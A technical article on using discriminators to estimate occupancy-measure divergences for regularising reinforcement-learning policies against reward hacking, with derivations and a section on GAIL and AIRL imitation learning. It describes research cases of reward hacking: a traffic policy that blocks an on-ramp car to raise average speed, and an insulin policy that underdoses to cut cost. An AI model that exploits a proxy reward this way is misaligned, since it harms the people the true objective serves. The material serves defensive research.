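# Discriminator-based estimation of occupancy divergences for policy regularisation

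## Occupancy measures and the divergence to be estimated

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Discriminator-based estimation of occupancy divergences is used to keep that program close to another one that its designers already trust. The training algorithm measures closeness by comparing which situations the two programs get into and what they do there. Nobody can compute that comparison directly in a realistic environment, so practitioners train a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the two programs' data apart, and turn its output into a penalty on the reward. The idea comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead uses it to stop a program from collecting reward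 in ways that its designers never wanted.

### States, policies and return

At each time step the environment is in some state s, and the program takes an action a. In a medical simulation, the state might be a diabetic patient's recent blood-glucose readings and the action a dose of insulin. The environment then produces a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. A policy π, usually a neural network, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its return J(π, R) is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the whole sum by 1 − γ puts the return on the same scale as a single reward.

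Policy-gradient methods run a policy, record the results, and adjust the network so that actions that turned out better than average become more probable. A standard example is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive for a large change in any single update. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so PPO alone does not keep a policy near a trusted one.

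That trusted policy is the reference policy, π_ref, which some papers call the "base" or "safe" policy. It need not be very good. In the traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues use, it imitates a standard model of human driving. For a language model, it is typically the model before reinforcement learning.

### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure μ_π is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

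μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a, when π acts)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one, so μ_π is a probability distribution. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) call it the policy's statistical "footprint" in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*.

Return is simply the average reward under this distribution:

J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a), summing over all pairs (s, a)

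Adding up discounted rewards step by step gives the same total as multiplying each state-action pair's reward by its discounted number of visits and summing over pairs, so a policy affects its return only through its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy earn the same return under every reward function, including one that nobody has written down. Laidlaw and colleagues note that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the difference in return is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, so nearly equal occupancies give nearly equal returns.

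### KL and χ² divergence

Two common measures of the gap use the occupancy ratio, μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a), which is how many times as often the trained policy visits a state-action pair as the reference policy does. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the trained policy's samples. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence is the average of the ratio minus one over the same samples. Both divergences are zero when the two occupancies are equal and positive otherwise.

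Suppose an environment's state-action pairs fall into three groups: ordinary ones, unusual ones, and a few exploits where the reward function is badly wrong. The occupancy ratio is constant within each group, so each group can be treated as a single pair.

| Group | Reference occupancy | Policy occupancy | Ratio | Contribution to KL | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
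| Unusual | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.60 | 3.80 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.52 | 3.84 |

The trained policy spends a fifth of its time in the exploit group, which accounts for nearly all of the χ² divergence. The group dominates KL less because KL uses the logarithm of the ratio, and log 20 is about 3. The gap between the two divergences widens as the exploits get rarer under the reference policy. If the reference spent 0.1% of its time there instead of 1%, and the rest in the unusual group, KL would rise to about 0.96 and χ² to about 40.

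*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Audrey Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies the training of language models on fixed preference data. It describes χ² as the more aggressive regulariser, because a small χ² forces KL to be small, but χ² can be large even when KL is small. The paper also points out that χ², unlike KL, measures how far the accuracy of a reward model trained on the reference policy's data carries over to a new policy.

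### How similar actions lead to different states

A cheaper way to hold a policy near a reference is an action-distribution penalty. It takes the states that the trained policy visits and averages, over those states, the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. What it leaves out is visible once the occupancy ratio is split in two. The occupancy of a pair is the occupancy of the state times the probability of the action, so

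μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) = [μ_π(s) / μ_ref(s)] × [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

The action-distribution penalty registers only the second factor.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the first factor with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the policy doses insulin. The training reward gives weight to the cost of insulin, whereas the designer cares about the patient's health. Their example policy has action probabilities close to the reference policy's, but is somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin. The patient's typical glucose levels nevertheless end up far outside the healthy range. Each dose is only a little too small, but the effects accumulate because each decision starts from the glucose level left by the previous one.

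In a construction from their proofs, a policy stays in a good state until it takes an action that moves it permanently to a bad one. The reference policy takes that action with probability 1% per step and the altered policy with probability 2%. The KL divergence between those action probabilities is only about 0.004, but with γ = 0.99 the reference policy spends about half its discounted time in the bad state and the altered policy about two thirds.

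### Reward hacking and the bound on true reward

The insulin example has two reward functions. The policy trains on the proxy reward, while the designer cares about the true reward, which the training algorithm never observes. A proxy is usually a reasonable substitute as long as the policy behaves normally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, ICLR 2025) makes this precise by requiring the proxy and true rewards to have a correlation r above zero over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. The two may disagree without limit on other pairs. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true reward depends on commute times. The optimised policy permanently stops a car on the on-ramp,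 so highway traffic flows freely but the cars stuck behind the stopped car never arrive.

The three-group example also shows this. Let the proxy reward be 1 in the ordinary group, 0 in the unusual group and 2 in the exploit group, and let the true rewards be 1, 0 and −2. Under the reference policy, the two rewards have a correlation of about 0.40 because the exploit group, where they conflict, is rare. Moving from the reference to the trained policy raises the proxy return from 0.92 to 1.00 and lowers the true return from 0.88 to 0.20.

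Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues limits how bad such a drop can be. Write σ_proxy and σ_true for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then

[J(π, R_true) − J(π_ref, R_true)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R_proxy) − J(π_ref, R_proxy)] / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref)) }

The left side is the improvement in true reward, which nobody can measure during training. The right side contains the improvement in proxy reward, less a charge for moving away from the reference occupancy. Rescaling it and dropping the constants gives an objective for training:

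maximise J(π, R_proxy) − λ · √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref), with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty, and the weight λ grows towards σ_proxy as the correlation r weakens. In the example, λ is about 0.28 and √χ² is 1.96, so the penalty is about 0.55. After this penalty, the trained policy scores 0.45 against the reference policy's 0.92, so the objective no longer favours the trained policy. In practice, the designer would not know r exactly, because it depends on the unobserved true reward, and would have to guess λ or try several values.

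After both rewards are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the standardised proxy minus r times the standardised true reward has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under that policy. The average of this difference under the trained policy is therefore the sum, over all pairs, of the difference at each pair times the change in occupancy at that pair. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the product of the square roots of two sums of squares, this average is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

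The theorem's support condition requires that the trained policy never visit a pair that the reference policy never visits. Otherwise the ratio would divide by zero and χ² would be infinite. The condition also matters in practice, because a correlation over the reference policy's data does not constrain the true reward outside that data. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, need the same condition for a sharper bound, which they get by solving for the worst true reward consistent with a given r. Their bound subtracts the squared standardised proxy gain from χ² before taking the square root. In the three-group example, Theorem 5.1 allows the true return to fall by up to 3.8 standard deviations. The sharper bound allows a fall of up to 1.67, which is exactly how far the return falls. Both results are lower bounds, so neither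 guarantees an improvement when it is below zero.

### Why the divergence has to be estimated

In a small enough problem, one can calculate μ_π directly. It obeys a balance equation that Zhu and colleagues liken to a conservation law. The time spent in a state comes either from episodes that start there or from other states that lead into it.

μ_π(s) = (1 − γ) · P(episode starts in s) + γ · Σ μ_π(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′), summing over all pairs (s′, a′)

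With a few hundred states and a table of transition probabilities, computing an occupancy measure means solving a modest system of linear equations. But a traffic or glucose simulator has states that are continuous or too numerous to list, and it produces samples of the next state but no formula for their probabilities. The two occupancy measures therefore have no closed form, and neither does the divergence between them.

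One can still run both policies and collect samples. Counting visits is of little use in a continuous state space, because two runs almost never reach exactly the same state, so the raw counts would give a ratio of zero or infinity nearly everywhere. The estimate has to generalise from nearby samples, so practitioners use a neural-network classifier.

Language models that write a single response to a prompt are an exception, because their occupancy ratio can be computed directly. One can treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action that ends the episode. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call this a degenerate, single-step decision problem. Both policies face the same distribution of prompts, so the prompt's probability cancels and the occupancy ratio is π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s), where the two models supply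 the probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues state in Lemma A.6 that, for KL, χ² and every other divergence of the same family, the occupancy divergence therefore equals the action-distribution divergence averaged over prompts. In their language-model experiments, they accordingly computed the penalty from the models' probabilities, without a discriminator.

The exception still holds if each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a separate action. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this setup, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and each transition appends the chosen token. Lemma A.7 covers such environments. It requires that the start and every transition be deterministic, and that exactly one sequence of actions lead to each state. The occupancy of a state-action pair is then the product of the action probabilities along the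 only path to it, times a factor that depends on the time step and cancels in the occupancy ratio. Under these conditions, the occupancy KL equals the summed KL between the token distributions, up to a constant factor. The lemma does not extend this equality to χ², but χ² still follows from the ratio, which is available from the models' own probabilities.

Most other environments break both conditions. Their transitions are random, and even in deterministic environments many action sequences usually lead to the same state, as when different dosing histories leave a patient with the same glucose level. The occupancy of that state is then a sum over all the histories that end there, each weighted by unknown transition probabilities, and the weights no longer cancel.

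Language models that act as agents, calling tools over many steps, fall in between. Zhang and colleagues model them as acting under uncertain transitions with only a partial view of the world, and Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for them. How the ratio can be obtained depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the agent's full transcript, each state still has a single history, and the probabilities of the tools' replies cancel from the ratio even though the replies are random. If it is the condition of the files or accounts that the agent acts on, many transcripts lead to the same state, and the ratio has to be estimated from samples again.

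## How a trained classifier yields an occupancy ratio

Training a classifier on samples from both policies gives the occupancy ratio in one step and doesn't require knowing the environment's transition probabilities. One could also estimate μ_π and μ_ref separately and divide one by the other, but Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, warn that this is unstable and gets worse as the number of variables grows. Where the denominator is close to zero, a small error in it becomes a large error in the ratio.

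### The optimal discriminator

Take equally many state-action pairs from the trained policy and from the reference policy. For each pair the discriminator outputs a number, the logit d(s, a), which a fixed formula converts into the probability that the pair came from the trained policy:

D(s, a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(s, a)))

Training minimises the logistic loss, also called binary cross-entropy. It is the average of −log D over the trained policy's samples plus the average of −log(1 − D) over the reference policy's samples. Written with the logit, and with E_π and E_ref for averages under the two occupancy measures, it is

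L(d) = E_π[log(1 + e^(−d))] + E_ref[log(1 + e^d)]

Suppose there is unlimited data and the network is flexible enough to fit each pair independently of the others. One can then minimise the loss pair by pair. A single pair contributes

−μ_π · log D − μ_ref · log(1 − D)

The derivative with respect to D is zero when μ_π / D = μ_ref / (1 − D). The second derivative is positive, so this point is a minimum, and solving for D gives

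D* = μ_π / (μ_π + μ_ref)

The odds D* / (1 − D*) are therefore μ_π / μ_ref, which is the occupancy ratio. The logit is the logarithm of the odds:

d* = log(μ_π / μ_ref)

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) gives the same proof for imitation learning, but with the expert's occupancy in the numerator and the trained policy's in the denominator, which reverses the sign of the logit.

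In the three-group example from the previous section, 1,000 samples from each policy would contain about 200 exploit pairs from the trained policy and 10 from the reference. A discriminator that had learned these proportions would give an exploit pair a probability of 200/210, or 0.95, of coming from the trained policy. It would give ordinary pairs 600/1,500, or 0.40, and unusual pairs 200/290, or 0.69. Dividing each probability by one minus itself recovers the ratios, which are 20 for exploit pairs, 0.67 for ordinary pairs and 2.22 for unusual pairs. The ratio is more sensitive to small changes in probability when the probability is close to one. Raising the probability by 0.01 moves the ordinary ratio only from 0.67 to 0.69, but it moves the exploit ratio from 20 to about 25.

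Other losses would also work. Hines and Miles explain that, for a broad class of classification losses, training the classifier amounts to minimising a measure of the error in the ratio. These losses have the same optimum but penalise departures from it differently. Minimising the logistic loss conveniently gives the ratio itself, whereas *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) notes that some other losses recover it only up to an unknown constant factor.

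### From logits to KL and χ²

KL and χ² are both averages, over the trained policy's samples, of some function of the occupancy ratio. Putting the discriminator's output in place of the true ratio gives what statisticians call plug-in estimates:

KL estimate = average of d over the trained policy's samples

χ² estimate = average of e^d − 1 over the trained policy's samples

With the optimal logits of −0.41, 0.80 and 3.00, these formulas give the 0.52 and 3.84 calculated earlier. One discriminator can therefore estimate either divergence, and Laidlaw and colleagues use the same logistic loss for both of their penalties. In generative adversarial networks (GANs), a discriminator learns to tell generated data from real data. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (2016) makes the more general point that a ratio learned with one divergence as the training objective can be used in the formula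 for another.

### Why classification accuracy is a poor guide

Accuracy depends only on whether each logit is above or below zero. The optimal discriminator in the example labels 65% of the samples correctly, and any positive logit for the exploit pairs would give the same accuracy. The divergence estimates, however, depend heavily on the size of that logit. The table varies it while keeping the other two logits at their correct values.

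| Logit for exploit pairs | Accuracy | Logistic loss | KL estimate | χ² estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 (correct) | 65% | 1.229 | 0.52 | 3.84 |
| 2.00 | 65% | 1.236 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| 4.00 | 65% | 1.233 | 0.72 | 10.76 |
| −0.41 (same as ordinary pairs) | 55.5% | 1.378 | −0.16 | −0.02 |

A logit of 4 instead of 3 raises the loss by only about 0.3% but almost triples the χ² estimate. The loss barely changes because exploit pairs make up only about a tenth of the samples and the discriminator already classifies nearly all of them correctly. KL is less sensitive because it uses the logit directly, while χ² uses its exponential. The problem is worst when the two policies behave very differently. Rhodes and colleagues found that a classifier can then reach almost perfect accuracy while estimating the ratio poorly, mainly because of finite-sample error.

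The last row has negative estimates, which no true divergence can have. The true χ² is the sum of (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref over all pairs, and every term is zero or more. The plug-in estimate can be negative because it averages e^d − 1, which is negative wherever the logit d is negative. A discriminator that classifies exploits as ordinary behaviour will produce mostly negative terms. The training objective of the previous section contains √χ², so it has no real value when the estimate falls below zero.

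One check on the estimated ratio needs only the reference samples. The true ratio averages 1 under the reference policy, because multiplying μ_ref by μ_π / μ_ref and summing over pairs gives the total of μ_π, which is 1. With an exploit logit of 4, the estimated ratio averages 1.35 instead. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026), which uses classifiers to compare simulated datasets, rescales its ratios so that this average is 1. In the example, rescaling lowers the χ² estimate from 10.8 to 7.7, still twice the true value, because the error is in one group and the correction applies to all three. The paper lists other checks, including weighting the reference samples by the ratio, which should reproduce the other dataset's distribution if the ratio is right. For the insulin policy, one could weight the reference policy's glucose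 readings and compare their histogram with the trained policy's.

### What the discriminator takes as input

A discriminator that receives only states estimates the ratio of state occupancies, μ_π(s) / μ_ref(s). Laidlaw and colleagues show that their Theorem 5.1 still holds with this ratio if neither reward function depends on the action. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) uses a state-only discriminator to learn from recordings of an expert's states. The previous section split the occupancy ratio into a state factor and an action factor, which suggests a hybrid for policy regularisation. When both policies are networks with known action probabilities, one can train the discriminator on states alone and add log π(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s) to its logit. The sum is a logit for the state-action pair, and only its state part has estimation error.

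Some imitation methods replace state-action pairs with transitions, which are pairs of consecutive states. *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* (Arumugam, Dey and colleagues, 2020) does so because many recordings of experts, such as videos, do not include the actions. Replacing the action with the next state discards information whenever different actions can lead to the same next state. Adding the next state to a state-action pair does not change the ratio at the optimum, because the transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel.

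Discarding information can lower the true KL or χ² divergence, sometimes severely, but cannot raise it. Suppose the discriminator's input in the three-group example omits the one variable that distinguishes exploit pairs from ordinary ones. These two groups then merge into one, with an occupancy of 0.80 under the trained policy and 0.91 under the reference, so its ratio is 0.88. Even a perfect discriminator would give a χ² of 0.15 instead of 3.84.

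Training the discriminator on state-action pairs rather than states alone does not always produce a better policy. With χ² penalties, Laidlaw and colleagues obtained higher true reward from state-action pairs in the traffic simulation (−1.15 thousand, against −2.18 thousand from states alone), but from states alone in a pandemic simulation (−10.68, against −11.17 from state-action pairs). Each figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty weight.

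### Unequal sample sizes

The derivation assumed equally many samples from each policy. If one pools n_π samples from the trained policy with n_ref from the reference and gives every sample the same weight, the optimal logit becomes

d* = log(μ_π / μ_ref) + log(n_π / n_ref)

With ten times as many reference samples, every logit drops by 2.30. Without a correction, the KL estimate in the example would fall from 0.52 to −1.79 and the χ² estimate from 3.84 to −0.52. The shift is a constant that one can subtract in the KL formula, but it multiplies every ratio in the χ² formula by the same factor.

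*E-valuator* (2025), which applies the method to step-by-step scores of AI agents, corrects for unequal class proportions by multiplying the classifier's odds by the ratio of those proportions. Laidlaw and colleagues collect the same number of trajectories from each policy and average the loss over each set separately, so each policy has equal total weight. Neither method guarantees a good estimate from an imperfectly trained classifier. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical experiments by Awaya and colleagues in which classifier-based ratios were severely biased when the sample sizes differed or the two distributions overlapped poorly.

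### Whether to discount the samples

The occupancy measure weights a visit at time step t by γᵗ. The steps recorded in a dataset all have equal weight unless the programmer adds this discount. Without it, the discriminator estimates a ratio of undiscounted occupancies.

The difference can be large. In the previous section's two-state example, where one policy moves to the bad state with probability 1% per step and the other with probability 2%, the discounted χ² between their state occupancies is 0.11 at γ = 0.99. If episodes instead last 1,000 steps and all steps are weighted equally, both policies spend at least 90% of their time in the bad state, and χ² falls to 0.03.

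Ahn, Shim and Lee (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon*, identify this mismatch in imitation learning from fixed datasets. In their tests on a simulated hopping robot, two existing algorithms performed steadily worse as the discount factor γ was lowered, and they trace the decline mainly to discriminators trained on undiscounted data. They consider the mismatch negligible when γ is large and the trajectories are long. The two-state example suggests that the policy's behaviour must also settle quickly compared with 1/(1 − γ) steps. The example doesn't meet this condition, because settling takes about 100 steps and 1/(1 − γ) is also 100.

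Reinforcement learning code normally leaves out the discount. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in the Stable Baselines library omit this weighting when they update the policy. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) adds that, as data accumulate, the recorded state frequencies converge to the undiscounted distribution. The algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues write out also averages over the collected trajectories without discount weights. A practical reason to tolerate this is that, with discounting at γ = 0.99, a sample from step 500 would have less than 1% of the weight of a sample from the first step, so most of a long recording would hardly influence the discriminator.

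The proof of Theorem 5.1 uses only the fact that return is the average reward under the occupancy measure. The bound therefore also holds for undiscounted average reward, provided that the correlation r, the standard deviations and χ² are all defined using undiscounted occupancies. The proof does not justify combining an undiscounted χ² with a discounted return.

### The variational lower bound

The logistic loss is one case of a more general method. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) builds on a bound by Nguyen and colleagues that covers all f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average, under μ_ref, of f(μ_π / μ_ref), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For KL, f(u) = u log u, and for χ², f(u) = (u − 1)².

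A convex function never falls below its tangent lines. The line with slope t can be written as t·u − f*(t), where f* is called the convex conjugate of f, so f(u) ≥ t·u − f*(t) for every t. Now let u be the occupancy ratio at a pair, let t be any number T(s, a) that a network outputs for that pair, and average both sides under μ_ref. Averaging T times the ratio under μ_ref is the same as averaging T under μ_π, which gives

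D_f(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) ≥ E_π[T] − E_ref[f*(T)]

The right side contains no unknown ratio, so one can estimate it from samples and train the network to make it as large as possible. It equals the divergence only when T = f′(μ_π / μ_ref), the slope of f at the true ratio. For the two divergences used here, writing r̂ = e^d for the estimated ratio, the bounds are

KL ≥ 1 + E_π[d] − E_ref[r̂]

χ² ≥ 2 · E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂²] − 1

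Nowozin and colleagues tested the approach on a one-dimensional problem where they could also calculate the divergences numerically. They fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of several, using a discriminator with two hidden layers of 64 units. For all five divergences, the trained objective was below the exact minimum. The gap was small for KL (0.280 against 0.283) and larger for the Jeffrey divergence (0.515 against 0.571), which is a symmetric version of KL.

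The logistic loss corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture. For any discriminator with loss L, twice this divergence is at least 2 log 2 − L. In the three-group example, the lowest possible loss is 1.229, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.08. The plug-in estimates of KL and χ², by contrast, can err in either direction, as the 10.76 in the table shows.

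One can still check the logits from a logistic-loss discriminator by inserting them into the two bounds above and comparing the results with the plug-in estimates. The bounds and estimates agree when the logits are correct. With an exploit logit of 4, the KL bound is 0.37 while the plug-in estimate is 0.72, and the χ² bound is −8.1 while the plug-in estimate is 10.8. A wide gap therefore suggests that the logits are wrong, even when accuracy and loss look normal.

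Using a lower bound as a penalty also has drawbacks. An imperfect discriminator makes the bound too small, so the penalty for leaving the reference occupancy is too weak. The inequality also may not hold for averages over a finite sample, because a network that has memorised its training data can push the estimate above the true divergence.

### Wasserstein critics measure distance without a ratio

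GAN researchers often replace the discriminator with a Wasserstein critic, a network whose outputs for any two inputs can differ by at most the distance between those inputs. Training maximises the difference between the critic's average outputs on the two datasets. The largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the minimum average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

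If the three groups of the running example sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the best critic outputs each pair's position. Its average is 0.60 for the trained policy and 0.11 for the reference, so the distance is 0.49. In the earlier variant where the reference policy visits exploits a tenth as often, χ² is about ten times as large, but the distance rises only to 0.50. The best critic is the same function in both cases, so nobody could recover the ratio from its output.

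*Bridging the Gap Between f-GANs and Wasserstein GANs* (Song and Ermon, 2019) uses the variational bound to explain why the Wasserstein objective does not yield a ratio. The objective corresponds to a function f that is 0 at 1 and infinite everywhere else. This function has no derivative, so T = f′(μ_π / μ_ref) cannot be inverted to find the ratio. The paper's hybrid of the two GANs recovers a ratio by also optimising a weight for each sample.

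Wasserstein distance has an advantage when the two policies share few states, because it stays finite as long as the states lie a finite distance apart. But it depends on how the designer measures distance between states, and a rare, disastrous state may lie close to a common, harmless one. It also cannot replace χ² in Theorem 5.1, which depends on how rare each pair is under the reference policy.

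### A direct check of the ratio

In the glucose simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues compared a discriminator's estimate of the log ratio of two policies' state occupancies with the exact value. The policies were the reference policy and one trained with their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). They plotted the estimated and exact log ratios against glucose level. The two curves lie close together, and the paper concludes that the discriminator approximates the log ratio accurately enough to estimate both divergences.

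This is direct evidence that the method can work with a real network and finite data, but it covers one environment and one variable. The paper presents the match as a plot and gives no numerical error. A logarithmic scale also makes errors look smaller. An error of 0.5 in a log ratio of 3 changes the ratio itself by about 65%, and χ² depends on the ratio. ORPO had already penalised the trained policy for leaving the reference occupancy, so good agreement there is weak evidence of accuracy for a policy that has begun to exploit its reward function, where the ratios are larger and the reference data sparser. A stricter test would use an environment small enough to solve the balance equation exactly, and would report errors in KL and χ² at several stages of training, including for policies that hack their reward.

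## Classifier outputs as rewards in adversarial imitation learning

An imitation learner has recordings of an expert but no reward function. The expert could be, for example, a person steering a robot arm or a policy that already performs a task well. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) used a discriminator's output as the reward. Their method, GAIL, uses the same classifier as the previous section, with the expert's occupancy measure μ_E in place of μ_ref.

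The simplest alternative is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It never compares the states the cloned policy reaches with those the expert reaches. A cloned policy that makes a small mistake can drift into states missing from the recordings, where its predictions are worse, much as slightly low insulin doses add up in the glucose simulation.

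### The GAIL algorithm

Ho and Ermon started from inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. They proved that, if nothing restricts the inferred reward function, the two stages together produce a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. Only one policy has that occupancy measure, so one can skip the inference and match occupancies directly. With a finite set of recordings, however, an exact match would forbid every state-action pair that the expert happened not to visit. GAIL instead minimises a smoother measure of the gap, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between μ_π and μ_E. Each round has three steps:

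1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator's logistic loss, with the policy's pairs as one class and the expert's as the other.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward −log D, where D is the discriminator's probability that the pair came from the policy, and update the policy by reinforcement learning.

In a generative adversarial network for images, the generator learns by differentiating through the discriminator. GAIL cannot do that because the states the policy reaches depend on the environment's transitions, which are unknown, so it uses the discriminator's output as a reward instead. For the third step, Ho and Ermon used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update. The discriminator takes only one gradient step per round, so it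 is never quite optimal, and GAIL minimises the divergence only approximately.

### Comparison with behavioural cloning

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. They trained the expert policies on each task's real reward. Each recorded trajectory had only about 50 state-action pairs, and the datasets ranged from 1 trajectory on the simplest tasks to 240 on the humanoid. The table gives average returns on six of the tasks.

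| Task | Expert trajectories | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |

Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target, was the exception. With four trajectories, GAIL did worse there than a random policy, which scores −43.2. A bonus for randomness in the policy's actions raised GAIL's score to −32.4, still well below that of behavioural cloning.

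The size of GAIL's advantage over behavioural cloning depends partly on how the researchers prepared the data. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) followed the same protocol and kept only every twentieth step of each expert trajectory to make imitation harder. They say behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on complete trajectories. GAIL also needs up to 25 million steps of interaction with the environment per task, whereas behavioural cloning needs none.

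GAIL's advantage over behavioural cloning could come from matching states as well as actions, or from using a different divergence. Behavioural cloning minimises the KL divergence of the expert's actions from the policy's, averaged over the expert's states. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) tried to separate the two explanations by comparing behavioural cloning with two discriminator-based methods designed to minimise the occupancy KL in opposite directions. On HalfCheetah with four demonstrations, behavioural cloning scored −62, while the discriminator-based methods scored 8,043 and 7,924. The gap was also large on the other three simulated robots. They concluded that matching the expert's states accounts for most of the advantage. This finding parallels the argument for occupancy penalties over action-distribution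 penalties, although it comes from a setting with no task reward.

### Three rewards from one discriminator

Papers differ in which class D refers to. Here D is the probability that a pair came from the trained policy, so the logit d is log(μ_π / μ_E) at the optimum. Ho and Ermon use this convention, but many later papers make D the probability that the pair came from the expert, in which case GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D). Some papers mix the two. Kostrikov and colleagues write their training objective with D as the policy's probability and their reward formulas with D as the expert's. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives one reward with opposite signs in its background section and its algorithm. A programmer who copies the wrong sign will reward the policy for moving away from the expert.

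Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, uses the negated logit as its reward. A third common choice for the reward is log(1 − D). The next table shows all three rewards for the three-group example, with the former reference policy as the expert. The last column gives the reward for any pair once the policy matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere.

| Reward | Same reward if D labels the expert | Ordinary | Unusual | Exploit | At a perfect match |
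|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log D (GAIL) | −log(1 − D) | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| log(1 − D) | log D | −0.51 | −1.17 | −3.04 | −0.69 |
| −d (AIRL) | log D − log(1 − D) | 0.41 | −0.80 | −3.00 | 0 |

AIRL's reward is the sum of the other two rewards. All three rank the groups in the same order, but they differ in how strongly they discourage exploits. As a pair's occupancy ratio grows, GAIL's reward levels off at zero, while AIRL's reward and the third reward keep falling.

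One can identify the divergence that a reward reduces by calculating how fast each divergence grows when the policy visits a state-action pair slightly more often. A policy update holds the reward fixed, so it reduces a divergence if the reward equals minus this rate of growth, up to a constant. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as Ho and Ermon scale it, the rate is log D plus a constant, which gives GAIL's reward, −log D. For the KL divergence of μ_π from μ_E, the rate is d plus a constant, which gives AIRL's reward, −d. By the same calculation, log(1 − D) reduces twice the KL divergence of an equal mixture of the two occupancies from the expert's. Ghasemipour and colleagues treat log(1 − D) as GAIL's reward and match it to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the calculation supports Ho and Ermon, who match that divergence to −log D.

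When experts solve a task in several ways, the direction of the KL divergence affects which behaviour a policy copies. If some experts pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that blends them may drive into it. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that imitating one of the ways is usually enough, and that AIRL's direction of KL favours this, while GAIL and behavioural cloning often interpolate between them. Ghasemipour and colleagues found no evidence on their tasks for or against a general advantage of this direction, and noted that a proper test would need experts with several distinct behaviours. KL policy regularisation uses the same direction as AIRL, so its penalty is AIRL's reward multiplied by a weight.

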